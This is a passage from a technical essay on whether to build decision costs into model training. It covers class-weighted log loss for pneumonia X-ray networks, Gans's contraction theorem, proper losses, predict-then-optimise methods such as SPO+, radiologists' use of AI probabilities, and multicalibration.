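With the weighted network, neither group reaches the 1 percent threshold, so the doctor treats nobody. No other cutoff would help, since treating only the riskier group would cost 842 on average and treating everyone would cost 992. The outputs lack the information that would have justified treating half the patients, and no adjustment after training can restore it.

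The example assumes the contraction, though, and only works out its consequences. We still need to know whether 99:1 weights would cause one.

### The scale of the weights

At each probability $q$, the curvature of weighted log loss equals the curvature of plain log loss multiplied by

$$\rho(q)=\frac{w_0w_1}{(1-q)w_0+qw_1}.$$

The diminishing-value condition requires this multiplier to be below 1 between the two extremes. Gans proves that the difference between the two Bayes risks is convex only if neither weight exceeds 1, and warns that engineers have to check the condition for common choices of weights. Here is the multiplier for three ways to write the same 99:1 ratio:

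| Weights | $q$ near 0 | $q=0.01$ | $q=0.5$ | $q$ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 1.98 and 0.02 | 1.98 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 99 and 1 | 99 | 50 | 1.98 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the condition holds everywhere. In the second, it fails for every patient below the decision threshold. The boundary falls there because, for any two unequal weights that average 1, the multiplier crosses 1 exactly at the threshold. In the third row, weighted log loss bends more than plain log loss at every probability below 1, so the same proof with the roles reversed shows that weighted training learns at least as much as plain training.

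In the two-group example, with weights of 1.98 and 0.02, learning to separate the 0.2 percent group from the 1.4 percent group lowers the weighted loss by 0.0030 and the plain loss by 0.0025. The weighted network therefore has a stronger incentive to learn this distinction, even though the example assumes that it loses it. Halving the weights to 0.99 and 0.01 halves the reduction in weighted loss to 0.0015, which makes the incentive weaker than under plain log loss.

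In the theory, the scale of the loss matters because the learning cost is fixed. Doubling both weights doubles the gain from every split but not the learning cost, so the network learns more. Gans therefore compares losses only at a fixed scale, but the theory doesn't determine which scale is right when the two losses have different shapes. The experiments also didn't keep both weights below 1. On CIFAR-10, each cat image had a weight of about 9.2. For images that are very unlikely to show a cat, this violates the many-class version of the condition.

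Autor and colleagues argue that making all the weights larger wouldn't restore the incentive, because in practice the engineer would offset the larger loss with a lower learning rate to avoid numerical problems. They interpret their analysis as showing a distortion in the shape of the surface that gradient descent moves over, which rescaling doesn't remove.

That is a reasonable view of how people train networks, but it makes the contraction theorem harder to apply. If only the shape matters, we can't say that one loss bends less than another everywhere, only where each loss bends most relative to the rest of its range. At every scale, the multiplier is 99 times as large near $q=0$ as near $q=1$. This suggests that a weighted network will learn relatively more about low-risk patients and less about high-risk ones. If so, neither network has to be more informative than the other.

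### When neither network is more informative

The comparability condition fails even in an example that Gans uses to illustrate the contraction. The Bayes risk in the example is $q-(1-t)q^2$, which flattens as $t$ rises from 0 to 1. The learning cost is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(\mathbb E[Q^2]-\mu^2)^2$, where $\mu$ is the base rate and $\lambda$ scales the cost. What the network learns affects the expected risk and the learning cost only through $\mathbb E[Q^2]$. Their sum is lowest when $\mathbb E[Q^2]$ equals the smaller of $\mu^2+(1-t)/\lambda$ and $\mu$.

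Suppose the base rate is 0.2 and $\lambda$ is 10. At $t=0$, one solution is a network that assigns a risk of 0 to 71 percent of patients and 0.7 to the other 29 percent. At $t=0.5$, the corresponding network assigns a risk of 0 to 56 percent and 0.45 to the other 44 percent, which is less informative, as the theorem predicts. At $t=1$, the network learns nothing and assigns everyone the base rate of 0.2.

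But any other network with the same $\mathbb E[Q^2]$ is an equally good solution. At $t=0.5$, one of these assigns a risk of 0.9 to about 9 percent of patients and about 0.13 to the rest. A surgeon who considers an unnecessary operation four times as bad as a missed one would operate only if the risk is above 0.8. The first network, trained at $t=0$, never assigns a risk above 0.7, so it is useless to this surgeon. The network trained on the flatter loss at $t=0.5$ does identify patients the surgeon would operate on. Gans gets a clean ordering by choosing solutions in which the low-risk group always has a risk of exactly zero.

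He describes comparability as a substantive restriction. Without it, the network trained with preferences still can't be strictly more informative than the one trained without them. This weaker result also requires the diminishing-value condition, and it doesn't establish which network is better for a particular hospital's patients.

With more than two classes, $Q$ becomes a list of probabilities, and two networks can differ in many more ways. Gans extends both theorems to this case but says that comparability becomes a much stronger assumption. So the theory is most convincing for two classes, where the measured harm from weighting was tiny, and its assumptions are hardest to defend for the tasks with 10 to 100 classes, where the large losses occurred.

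### Losses suited to a threshold

There is a case for the opposite policy of choosing a loss that curves most where decisions change. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, describe every proper loss as a mixture of simpler losses, each with fixed penalties for false alarms and misses. Autor and colleagues explain that Buja and colleagues use this result to choose among proper losses.

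Each user in the mixture has a decision threshold $\tau$ and loses $\tau$ for a false alarm and $1-\tau$ for a miss. The doctor, for whom a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, has $\tau=0.01$. For a group with frequency $q$, the user's lowest expected loss is the smaller of $(1-q)\tau$ and $q(1-\tau)$. As a function of $q$, this loss has one sharp bend, at $q=\tau$. Adding up the losses of users over all thresholds gives a smooth Bayes risk, and its curvature at $\tau$ is the weight on users with that threshold.

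For plain log loss, the weight is $1/(\tau(1-\tau))$, which is about 101 at a threshold of 0.01 and 4 at 0.5. These weights apply to errors in probability, whereas the earlier calculation, in which an error increased the loss 25 times as much at 0.5 as at 0.01, used errors in log odds. The Brier score has a weight of 2 at every threshold. Log loss with class weights of 1.98 and 0.02 has a threshold weight of about 101 at 0.01 but only 0.16 at 0.5.

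Training with a proper loss therefore still involves preferences, despite the phrase "preference-free training." A proper loss is minimized by predicting the true probability, but it also determines which distinctions between patients lower the loss most. Weighted log loss becomes a proper loss too if we first convert the outputs back into probabilities, and it then puts much more of its weight on low thresholds than plain log loss does.

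The next table compares two ways to split a group in half. The figures are the reduction in loss per patient, and the last row uses the doctor's costs of 99 and 1:

| Measure | Splitting 0.5 into 0.4 and 0.6 | Splitting 0.01 into 0.005 and 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain log loss | 0.0201 | 0.0013 |
| Weighted log loss (1.98 and 0.02) | 0.0008 | 0.0014 |
| Brier score | 0.0100 | 0.000025 |
| Cost of the doctor's decisions | 0 | 0.25 |

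The first split is useless to this doctor, while the second reduces the expected cost by a quarter of a false alarm per patient. Yet plain log loss falls about 15 times as much for the first split as for the second. Weighted log loss ranks the splits correctly. If a network can learn only a limited number of distinctions and the doctor's threshold won't change, weighted log loss looks like the better training objective.

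An engineer could go further and put all the weight on a threshold of 0.01. But the loss would then change only when an output crossed 0.01, so it would have no useful slope for gradient descent. The network would also learn very little that helps a second hospital with a threshold of 0.2. A milder choice is a smooth loss that curves most near 0.01 but still curves elsewhere. For an example outside medicine, Autor and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Hummel and McAfee that uses the economic incentives in advertising auctions to design a loss for predicting clicks.

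The X-ray results count against this policy, at least in its crudest form. If the weighted loss had directed learning towards the distinctions that matter to the doctor, the weighted networks should have done better on that loss, but they did worse. They may have failed for reasons unrelated to the curvature, such as noisy training steps, so a tailored loss with milder weights is still worth testing.

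Gans also uses curvature to compare log loss with the Brier score. The curvature of log loss is always at least 4, while the Brier score's is 2. Under his assumptions, a network trained with log loss is therefore at least as informative as one trained with the Brier score, and at least as good for every user. The difference in curvature is largest for rare outcomes. In the table, log loss falls twice as much as the Brier score for the first split and about 53 times as much for the second.

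The scale of the loss also matters. Multiplying the Brier score by 10 raises its curvature to 20, which exceeds that of log loss for probabilities between about 0.05 and 0.95. Neither loss then has the higher curvature everywhere, so the theorem no longer ranks them. No multiple of the Brier score can match the curvature of log loss at probabilities very close to 0 or 1, so log loss keeps an advantage if those are the cases that matter.

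### What the theory leaves out about training

Gradient descent does not compare possible values of $Q$ and pick the one with the best balance of loss and learning cost. Autor and colleagues call their two-step model "as if" for this reason, and Gans says he doesn't assume any particular algorithm solves his problem. The model could still predict the results of training well, but showing that it does requires evidence about networks.

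The theory also has an odd implication for the main X-ray finding. By the first inequality in the proof, a network trained on the weighted loss has the lowest possible total of weighted Bayes risk and learning cost. It can have a higher weighted Bayes risk than the unweighted network only if its learning cost is lower. But both kinds of network had the same architecture, the same images and 40 epochs of training, so the engineer saved nothing on these. For the theory to explain the finding, weighted training must have saved some other quantity, which the theory doesn't identify.

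Caplin and colleagues call this quantity a pseudo-cost, since it may not correspond to any real use of resources. They suggest two ways ordinary software could make a network behave as though it had one. An engineer may use the loss to choose settings such as the amount of regularisation, and some programs use it to decide when to shorten the training steps or stop training. The second could have affected the X-ray experiments of Autor and colleagues, whose program divided the step size by ten whenever the validation loss stopped improving.

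Caplin and colleagues calculated which pseudo-costs would fit the losses of their own two-class X-ray networks. The pseudo-costs had to be highest for the networks trained with 70 percent of the weight on pneumonia and lowest for those trained with 99 percent. This is consistent with the idea that the milder weights led to more learning at a higher cost. But the researchers inferred the pseudo-costs from the same losses they are meant to explain. Comparing the pseudo-costs with a separate measurement, such as running time or energy use, would provide better evidence, and the researchers propose doing this.

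Gans gives regularisation as a more concrete mechanism. Class weights scale the loss but not the penalty on large parameters, so changing the weights shifts the balance between fitting the data and keeping the parameters small. In the extreme, the network might give nearly the same score to groups that the user needs to tell apart. This could happen, depending on the strength of the penalty, but in the earlier experiments on worst-served groups, strong penalties made weighting work better.

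The proof also assumes that the learning cost is the same for both losses, which is why the costs cancel. In a real network, the noisier steps of weighted training may make the same distinction harder to learn. The learning costs would then differ, and the proof would no longer apply. Weighted training might still lead to less learning, but because of the noise rather than the curvature.

The theory's learning cost also depends only on how far the network spreads patients apart, not on which image features it uses. A printed border and a faint shadow on the lung would be equally hard to learn if they separated patients equally well, but for a real network the border is probably much easier. Gans accepts this simplification, but it means the theory can't predict which features a weighted network will fail to learn.

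### A test on real predictions

Gans proposes a way to check for the contraction. The researcher first calibrates the outputs of both networks and makes sure that their averages match. For each cutoff $k$ between 0 and 1, the researcher then computes

$$\mathbb E[(\hat q-k)_+],$$

where $\hat q$ is the calibrated probability. This is the average amount by which patients' probabilities exceed $k$, with everyone below $k$ counted as zero. If the unweighted network is more informative, its curve is at least as high as the weighted network's at every cutoff. Curves that clearly cross would show that weighting had not simply reduced what the network learned.

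The curve's height at $k$, multiplied by the sum of the two error costs, is the benefit of the predictions to a user with that threshold, compared with treating nobody. In the two-group example, the height at 0.01 is 0.002 for the unweighted network and 0 for the weighted one. Multiplying 0.002 by 100 gives a benefit of 0.2 per patient, or 200 per 1,000 patients, which is the difference between the costs of 792 and 592. The hospital could therefore see which network was better at its own threshold, even if the curves crossed elsewhere.

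Gans did not run the test, and the earlier X-ray papers report average losses instead of these curves. Lower average loss under a few weightings is weaker evidence than a higher curve at every cutoff, because a network can do better on average and worse for some users. The saved outputs from those experiments would be enough to draw the curves, but the test set of Autor and colleagues has about 55 pneumonia cases, so the curves drawn from it would be quite uncertain.

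A crossing would count against the contraction theorem, but curves that didn't cross would not confirm that incentives were the cause. A network that learned less because its training steps were noisy could also have a lower curve at every cutoff. The experiment with random weights of 99, described in the last section, would help separate the two explanations.

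## When does putting the objective into training win?

Training on the user's objective can give better decisions when the model is too simple to get the probabilities right, or when the user can't turn good probabilities into good decisions. The separation theorem covers neither case, because it assumes the user sees accurate probabilities and acts on them correctly. For simple models, economists and operations researchers have worked out fairly exactly when training on the user's objective gives better decisions. The argument is weaker for users who have trouble acting on probabilities, because changing what they see usually works as well as changing the training.

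### Good fit, wrong decision

Suppose a hospital grades the whiteness of the lungs on each X-ray as 0, 1 or 2, and has records of 10,000 patients. It fits a logistic regression with log odds $a+bx$, where $x$ is the grade, by minimising plain log loss.

| Grade | Patients | With pneumonia | True risk | Fitted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 | 32 | 0.4% | 0.25% |
| 1 | 1,500 | 9 | 0.6% | 2.2% |
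| 2 | 500 | 96 | 19.2% | 16.8% |

The model is misspecified because it has to add the same amount to the log odds at each step, while in these records nearly all of the increase comes between grades 1 and 2. Its best fit therefore puts the risk at grade 1 far too high. A doctor who treats anyone whose predicted risk is above 1 percent will treat the grade 1 patients, causing 1,491 false alarms. Sending them home would miss 9 cases, which at that threshold count as much as 891 false alarms. Across all 10,000 patients, the errors are equivalent to 5,063 false alarms, when they could have been equivalent to 4,463.

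Now suppose the engineer picks $a$ and $b$ to minimise the cost of the decisions instead. Many settings bring the cost down to 4,463, including $a=-9$ and $b=3$. The risks are then 0.01, 0.25 and 4.7 percent, which are very inaccurate as probabilities, but only grade 2 is above the threshold, so every decision is right. A second hospital that used this model with a threshold of 10 percent would send the grade 2 patients home, although 19.2 percent of them have pneumonia. The original fit gives that hospital the right decisions.

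Class weights don't solve the problem here. If the engineer trains with 99:1 weights and converts the outputs back into probabilities, the risks are 0.34, 2.0 and 10.9 percent, so the doctor still treats grade 1. The weights improve the estimate for grade 0 but worsen the one for grade 2. Weighted log loss still rewards a close fit to every group's risk, while the decision depends only on whether each risk is above or below 1 percent. We therefore can't infer from the poor results of the weighted X-ray networks how networks trained on the decisions themselves would do.

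Changing the cutoff after training is also an easy repair. The original fit ranks the three grades correctly, so the engineer can test several cutoffs on the records and find that 5 percent works better than 1 percent. Lieli and White study the same problem in lending. They argue that applying a fixed cutoff to a probability of default fitted by maximum likelihood may work against the lender's objective, and they use German loan data to illustrate "context-specific" cutoffs. But a new cutoff can't help if the model ranks patients wrongly near the threshold. This can easily happen with several inputs, because a simple model may weight them to suit patients whose treatment was never in doubt.

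### Fitting only what the decision needs

*Predicting Binary Outcomes* (Elliott and Lieli, 2010) turned the idea of fitting to the decision into a general method. It builds on the fact that knowing the true probability at every input is enough for the best decisions but isn't necessary, because the model only needs to cross the decision threshold where the true probability does. If risk depends on one input and crosses the threshold twice, a quadratic can give the best decisions whatever the true curve's shape elsewhere.

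They also let the threshold vary from case to case. The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm, wants its loans to make money and to help particular groups. It values a successful loan to a needy borrower more, so the threshold for that borrower should be lower, even though neediness probably also affects the chance of repayment.

Their maximum utility estimator codes the outcome $Y$ as $1$ or $-1$ and chooses the parameters $\theta$ that maximise

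$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n b(X_i)\,\big[Y_i+1-2c(X_i)\big]\,\mathrm{sign}\,h(X_i,\theta).$$

Here $h$ is the model, and a positive value means to act. The threshold is $c$, and $b$ measures how much is at stake in each case. For the doctor, $c=0.01$. If $b$ is 1, a correct decision adds 1.98 to the sum for a sick patient and 0.02 for a healthy one, the same 99:1 ratio as before. When $c=0.5$, $b$ is constant and $h$ is linear, the method reduces to the maximum score estimator that Charles Manski introduced in 1975. The stakes $b$ affect the large-sample result only if the model can't reproduce all the right decisions.

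Elliott and Lieli report large possible gains over standard methods when the model is misspecified. They warn that a probability model can lead to very poor decisions even when its errors are too small for the usual specification tests to detect. In their simulations, the method could classify better than logistic regression and some off-the-shelf flexible methods.

The method is hard to use, though, because gradient descent has no slope to follow, as with a loss that puts all its weight on one threshold. Elliott and Lieli instead search with simulated annealing, which tries random changes and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. When the inputs take a limited set of values, *Binary classification with the maximum score model and linear programming* (Horowitz and Lee, 2025) avoids this search by rewriting the problem as two linear programs.

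The method can also overfit. A flexible rule can match the decisions in the training data by accident, and because the method ignores how close each case was to going the other way, it provides little sign that this has happened. Su (2021), in *Model selection in utility-maximizing binary prediction*, adds a penalty to reduce overfitting.

When the model is correct, tailoring the training loss to the user gains nothing in large samples. Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger (2016), in *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification*, compared proper losses that give different weights to users with different thresholds, and found that all of them lead to the same answer in that case. When the model is wrong, log loss is one choice among many. *Economic Interpretation of Probabilities Estimated by Maximum Likelihood or Score*, a paper in *Management Science*, proves that,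 among the probabilities a model can produce, maximum likelihood, which minimizes log loss, gives those that would have earned the most on the training data for a bettor with logarithmic utility. A user with a different attitude to risk may do better with bolder or more cautious probabilities.

### How wrong does the model have to be?

*How should parameter estimation be tailored to the objective?* (Hansen and Dumitrescu, 2020) compares two ways to fit a model that its user will score on new data. The innate estimator maximises the user's own score on the training data. The likelihood-based estimator fits a full probability model and then calculates which forecast would have the best expected score if that model is true.

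In one example, the forecaster's loss is $e^{u}-u$, where $u$ is the outcome $X$ minus the forecast. The loss rises quickly when the forecast is too low, as it might for someone predicting the height of a river. The best forecast is the logarithm of the average of $e^X$, which the innate estimator computes directly from the data. If $X$ is normally distributed, the best forecast equals $\mu+\tfrac12\sigma^2$, so the likelihood-based estimator plugs the estimated mean and variance into that formula.

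For normal data, the large-sample variance of the innate estimator is $(e^{\sigma^2}-1)/n$, compared with $(\sigma^2+\tfrac12\sigma^4)/n$ for the likelihood-based one. At $\sigma=1$ these are $1.72/n$ and $1.5/n$, so the innate estimator needs 15 percent more data for the same precision. At $\sigma=2$ it needs about 4.5 times as much, because a few very large values of $e^X$ dominate its average. Heavily weighted pneumonia cases dominate a training set in the same way.

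If $X$ isn't normal, $\mu+\tfrac12\sigma^2$ is generally the wrong target, and more data won't correct it. Hansen and Dumitrescu prove that the likelihood-based estimator's shortfall on new data then grows without bound as the set of new data grows. So if the model's error is fixed, the innate estimator always wins once the samples are large enough. They give no general threshold for where the ranking flips because, they say, it depends on the kind of error and the user's objective.

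In their example with $\sigma=1$, if the data are slightly skewed, the formula's answer is off by about one sixth of the skewness, ignoring finer features of the distribution. The innate estimator does better once the square of this error exceeds the difference between the two variances, $0.22/n$. That happens at a skewness of about 0.28 with 100 observations and 0.028 with 10,000.

An ordinary test would usually miss skewness that small. For normal data, the standard error of measured skewness is about 0.24 with 100 observations and 0.024 with 10,000, so the flip comes at little more than one standard error at either sample size. However, the two methods do about equally well near the flip, so choosing the wrong one there does little harm. A forecaster would have a better chance of detecting errors large enough to matter a great deal.

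Hansen and Dumitrescu find the same pattern in forecasts of financial volatility several periods ahead. They compare a direct method, which fits the model to the distant horizon, with a likelihood method, which fits it one period ahead and applies it repeatedly. The direct method did better when the underlying model was misspecified. With a more flexible model, the likelihood method did better, especially when the user's loss was asymmetric.

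### Decisions with many options

Operations researchers face the same choice in problems such as routing, inventory and investment. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, compare three methods:

- Estimate-then-optimise fits a probability model by maximum likelihood, then finds the best decision under that model.
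- Integrated estimation uses the same family of models but picks the parameters whose decisions would have cost least on the training data.
- Sample average approximation drops the model and picks the decision that would have cost least on the training data.

They measure regret, which is how much a decision's expected cost exceeds that of the best possible decision. When the model is correct and the sample is large, estimate-then-optimise has the lowest regret, followed by integrated estimation and then sample average approximation. The same order holds for both average regret and the probability that regret exceeds any given level. If the model is misspecified, the order reverses.

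The proof assumes that the expected cost is smooth and has a single best solution. Regret is then roughly proportional to the squared error in the estimated parameters. When the model is correct, the regret of all three methods shrinks as $1/n$, but maximum likelihood has the smallest constant because it has the lowest variance. When the model is wrong, maximum likelihood approaches the distribution closest to the truth in KL divergence, which may lead to a poor decision.

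Suppose a hospital pharmacy orders doses of a drug each morning, and running one dose short is 99 times as bad as having one left over. The best order is the 99th percentile of daily demand. If demand is normal, estimate-then-optimise orders the fitted mean plus 2.33 fitted standard deviations. The other methods both order the 99th percentile of past demand, because every order the pharmacy might make is the best one for some normal distribution. They need about 3.8 times as much data to be equally precise, because that percentile depends on a few extreme days.

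But suppose demand actually follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 100 doses, which has a much longer tail. A pharmacist who fits a normal distribution will order only 333 doses, even with unlimited data, when the best order is 461. The expected cost is then 592 a day instead of 461, or 28 percent more. A pharmacist with years of records would do better to use the 99th percentile of observed demand. With only 50 days of records, the highest demand so far is a very unreliable guide to that percentile, and even the wrong model may do better.

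### Predicting costs before choosing

The gap between the methods can be larger when the cost of a decision is linear in the unknown quantities, as in route planning. The total time for a route is the sum of the times for its roads, so the planner only has to predict the average time for each road. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed training the predictions on the decision error they cause. If $c$ is the list of true costs, $\hat c$ the prediction, $w^*(\hat c)$ the decision that looks best under the prediction and $z^*(c)$ the lowest cost actually possible, the SPO loss is

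$$\ell_{SPO}(\hat c,c)=c^\top w^*(\hat c)-z^*(c).$$

Suppose one road takes 30 minutes and another takes 32. Predictions of 10 and 12 minutes are far too low but still lead to the right road, so their SPO loss is 0. Predictions of 31.5 and 31 are within 1.5 minutes of the true times but lead to the wrong road, so their SPO loss is the 2 extra minutes of travel. Squared error is nevertheless lower for the second pair.

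Like the maximum utility estimator's objective, the SPO loss can jump when the decision changes, and it may have many local minima. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore train on SPO+, a convex substitute for which any local minimum is global. They prove that under mild conditions, minimising SPO+ leads to the right decisions in the limit. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Grigas, 2021) bounds the decision error that can remain when the SPO+ loss is nearly minimal. SPO+ is still used, for example in *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026). In the original experiments on shortest paths and investment portfolios, the gains were largest when the prediction model was misspecified.

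Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, show how much the direct approach can lose when the model is correct. They compare ordinary least squares followed by optimisation with choosing the model whose decisions cost least on the training data. Without further assumptions, both methods' regret shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors. But this rate allows for problems in which nearly every case is a close call. Let $\Delta(X)$ be the gap in expected cost between the best decision and the next best one for a case with inputs $X$. Hu and colleagues assume that

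$$P\big(0<\Delta(X)\le\delta\big)\le(\gamma\delta/B)^\alpha,$$

where $B$ and $\gamma$ set the scale and a larger $\alpha$ means fewer close calls. Their bounds on regret then shrink at these rates, again leaving out logarithms:

| Close calls | Least squares, then optimise | Train on the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction ($\alpha=0$) | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| Typical smooth problem ($\alpha=1$) | $n^{-1}$ | $n^{-2/3}$ |
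| Few ($\alpha=2$) | $n^{-3/2}$ | $n^{-3/4}$ |

The faster rates also require a model family of limited complexity. For least squares, a small average error must also guarantee a small error at almost every input. Hu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the rates in the last column if it assumes only that the family of decision rules is correct. Least squares does better because it also uses the model's information about the size of the costs.

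Their simplest example shows why this helps. The input $X$ is uniform between $-1$ and $1$, the average cost per unit of a decision is $X$, and the decision lies between $-1$ and $1$. The model predicts a cost of $X-\theta$, so the true $\theta$ is 0. Least squares estimates $\theta$ by averaging the differences between inputs and observed costs, so every observation improves the estimate. Training on the decisions uses only which side of $\theta$ each input falls on, so it can't distinguish between two values of $\theta$ with no observed input between them.

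They simulated this problem 500 times at each of many sample sizes from 32 to 2,048. On a plot of log regret against log sample size, the slope was $-1.02$ for least squares and $-0.669$ for training on the decisions. Halving the regret therefore takes about twice as much data with least squares and about 2.8 times as much with training on the decisions.

### The ranking in a routing experiment

Hu and colleagues then tested the methods on finding the fastest way across a five-by-five grid with 40 edges. The average time to cross each edge was a degree-5 polynomial in five inputs. They trained on between 50 and 1,000 examples and repeated each setting 50 times. They used SPO+ because training directly on the decisions was computationally infeasible.

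| Prediction model | What it can represent | Lower regret |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, with 31 polynomial terms | The exact truth | Least squares |
| Linear, with the five raw inputs | Only a rough approximation | SPO+ |
| Kernel regression | A close approximation | Least squares |

SPO+ got the best decisions out of the model with five raw inputs, but they could still be poor. Switching to the flexible kernel model and training it by least squares brought regret close to that of the exact model. An engineer with a bad model may therefore gain more by improving the model than by tailoring its training to the objective.

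The kernel comparison isn't entirely fair to SPO+. With more than 500 examples, SPO+ became too slow to solve with the standard optimiser, so Hu and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent. Some of SPO+'s higher regret may come from incomplete optimisation. But anyone using SPO+ on a large problem will have the same difficulty.

As Hu and colleagues point out, SPO+ is guaranteed to lead to the right decisions when the model is correct, but they expect least squares to do better in that case. The evidence that SPO+ has an advantage with misspecified models comes mainly from experiments.

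Large neural networks probably resemble the kernel model more than the five-input one, since they can approximate almost any relationship. Misspecification is therefore a weak reason to train a 99:1 preference into an X-ray network. It is a better reason to do so with a model deliberately kept simple, such as a shallow decision tree that a loan officer must be able to explain. Hu and colleagues recommend training on the decisions there, because it finds the best decisions such a model can give.

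### When the user misreads the probabilities

Even an excellent model can lead to bad decisions if people don't use its probabilities well. Gans cites a 2023 experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz in which radiologists received an AI system's probabilities for possible diagnoses and had been told that these were well calibrated. Many still overrode confident predictions with their own less accurate judgments. Radiologists and the AI worked so badly together that Agarwal and colleagues recommended giving many cases to one or the other, but not both.

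This is a problem for any policy that relies on the doctor to apply a threshold, but it isn't yet evidence for weighted training. If radiologists override the system because they trust their own judgment more, they may override a weighted score just as often. The experiment as Gans describes it compares using AI with not using it. To support weighted training, an experiment would need to compare weighted with unweighted outputs.

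Gans suggests that using probabilities takes attention, and builds a model with a penalty for it. The doctor can ignore the system and treat every patient according to the base rate, or study its output and then make the best decision. The penalty for studying the output is $\lambda$ times the mutual information between the output and the diagnosis, which measures how much the output reduces uncertainty about whether the patient is sick. A more informative system therefore takes more attention to use.

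Let $Q_0$ and $Q_1$ be what the unweighted and weighted networks have learned, $V$ the value of the best decision, and $I$ the mutual information. If the doctor would use either system, the weighted one is better when

$$\lambda\big[I(Y;Q_0)-I(Y;Q_1)\big]>\mathbb E[V(Q_0)]-\mathbb E[V(Q_1)].$$

The left side is the attention saved, and the right side is the value of the information lost. If the unweighted system takes so much attention that the doctor ignores it, a less informative system that the doctor uses can also be better.

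For example, suppose 8 in 1,000 patients have pneumonia and the two networks sort them like this:

| Network | Groups | Information (nats) | Benefit per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 50% at 0.2% risk, 49% at 1.2%, 1% at 11.2% | 0.0040 | 0.20 |
| Weighted | 50% at 0.2% risk, 50% at 1.4% | 0.0025 | 0.20 |

The benefit is the reduction in cost compared with treating nobody, measured in false alarms. It is 0.20 per patient for both networks, because the doctor treats the same half of the patients with each. If attention costs 60 false alarms per nat, studying the unweighted output costs 0.24 per patient, which is more than the benefit, so the doctor ignores it. Studying the weighted output costs 0.15, which leaves a net benefit of 0.05.

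The result holds only if no information the doctor needs is lost. In the earlier example where weighting left groups at 0.7 and 0.9 percent, the weighted network's output never changed a decision, so it would be useless however little attention it required.

The attention model also leaves out the failure in the radiologist experiment. Its doctors either ignore the system or use it perfectly, so they never study a good prediction and then wrongly override it. Gans presents preference embedding as a way to automate the threshold calculation, but the formal model treats that calculation as effortless. Preference embedding reduces effort in the model only by giving the doctor less information. We don't know whether less information takes less effort to read in practice. A doctor may find a score of 0.84 no easier to read than a probability of 0.05, even if the score carries less information.

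### Simplifying the display instead

Gans himself replies to the attention argument that a designer can keep the unweighted network and simplify what the doctor sees, for instance by showing a few risk categories or a recommendation. The reversal occurs only if simplifying the output takes the doctor some effort. Otherwise the doctor could always reduce the more informative output to the less informative one, and would never be worse off with it.

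In the example, the designer can use the unweighted network and label everyone above 1 percent "treat" and everyone else "do not treat". These labels divide the patients into the same two groups as the weighted network, with the same attention cost and the same benefit. The unweighted network also distinguishes patients at 1.2 percent from those at 11.2 percent, so a specialist with a threshold of 5 percent can set her own labels from its output. She can't identify her patients with the weighted network, because it puts both in the same group.

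If the doctor habitually treats anyone with a score above 0.5, the designer can accommodate that habit by adding $\log 99$ to the network's final log odds. An engineer who can retrain the network can almost certainly make this one-number change to its output, so a user's limited attention is rarely a reason to change the training.

Simple labels also have a drawback when the doctor knows something the network doesn't. Suppose an examination is reassuring enough to divide a patient's odds of pneumonia by 5, whichever group the patient is in. A risk of 1.2 percent then falls to 0.24 percent, low enough to send the patient home, but a risk of 11.2 percent falls only to 2.5 percent, and the doctor should still treat. A doctor who sees only "treat" has to assume the average risk for patients with that label, which is 1.4 percent. The examination lowers that to 0.28 percent, so the doctor would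 send both patients home. The designer can reduce such errors by adding a third label for high-risk patients, or by showing the recommendation first and the probability on request.

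## Can one trained model serve many objectives, including fairness rules?

One model can serve users who weigh errors differently only if its outputs separate the patients those users need to treat differently. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a hospital's patients fall into two equal groups with true pneumonia risks of 0.1 and 0.5, and the model gives everyone a score of 0.3. The score is calibrated, because 30 percent of the patients who get it have pneumonia. A doctor who considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm treats patients who score above 0.2, so she treats everyone. Among 200 patients, this causes 140 false alarms. Treating only the second group would cause 50 false alarms and 10 misses, which together are as bad as 90 false alarms. No rule that uses only the score can do this well, because both groups have the same score and treating nobody would be as bad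 as 240 false alarms.

### Calibration within many groups

Multicalibration rules out this failure for a chosen list of groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018 in research on fairness. It requires a model to be calibrated within every group on the list as well as overall. In the notation of Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, a model $p$ is multicalibrated for a set of functions $G$ if

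$$\mathbb E\big[g(X)\,(Y-p(X))\mid p(X)\big]=0\quad\text{for every } g \text{ in } G.$$

Here $Y$ is 1 for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones. If $g$ is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, the condition means that 30 percent of the members with a score of 0.3 have pneumonia. The groups can overlap, and any function of the inputs can define one. In the example, the score is 0.2 too high for the first group and 0.2 too low for the second. A model whose only input is the patient's group can satisfy the condition only by giving the first group a score of 0.1 and the second a score of 0.5.

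*Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of multicalibration based on covariance. The engineer sorts patients into cells and gives everyone in a cell its observed pneumonia rate. The sorting is multicalibrated for a class $C$ of models if, in an average cell, the output of each model in $C$ has a covariance of at most $\alpha$ with the diagnosis. Once we know a patient's cell, the models in $C$ can add very little. The covariance between belonging to the second group and having pneumonia is 0.1 when both groups share one cell, and 0 when each group has its own.

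An algorithm builds such a model by searching $C$ for a model that still correlates with the diagnosis inside some cell, using that model to refine the cells, and repeating until it finds no more. The search requires a weak learner for $C$, which is an algorithm that finds a model at least somewhat better than guessing whenever some model in $C$ predicts the diagnosis reasonably well.

### The omniprediction theorem

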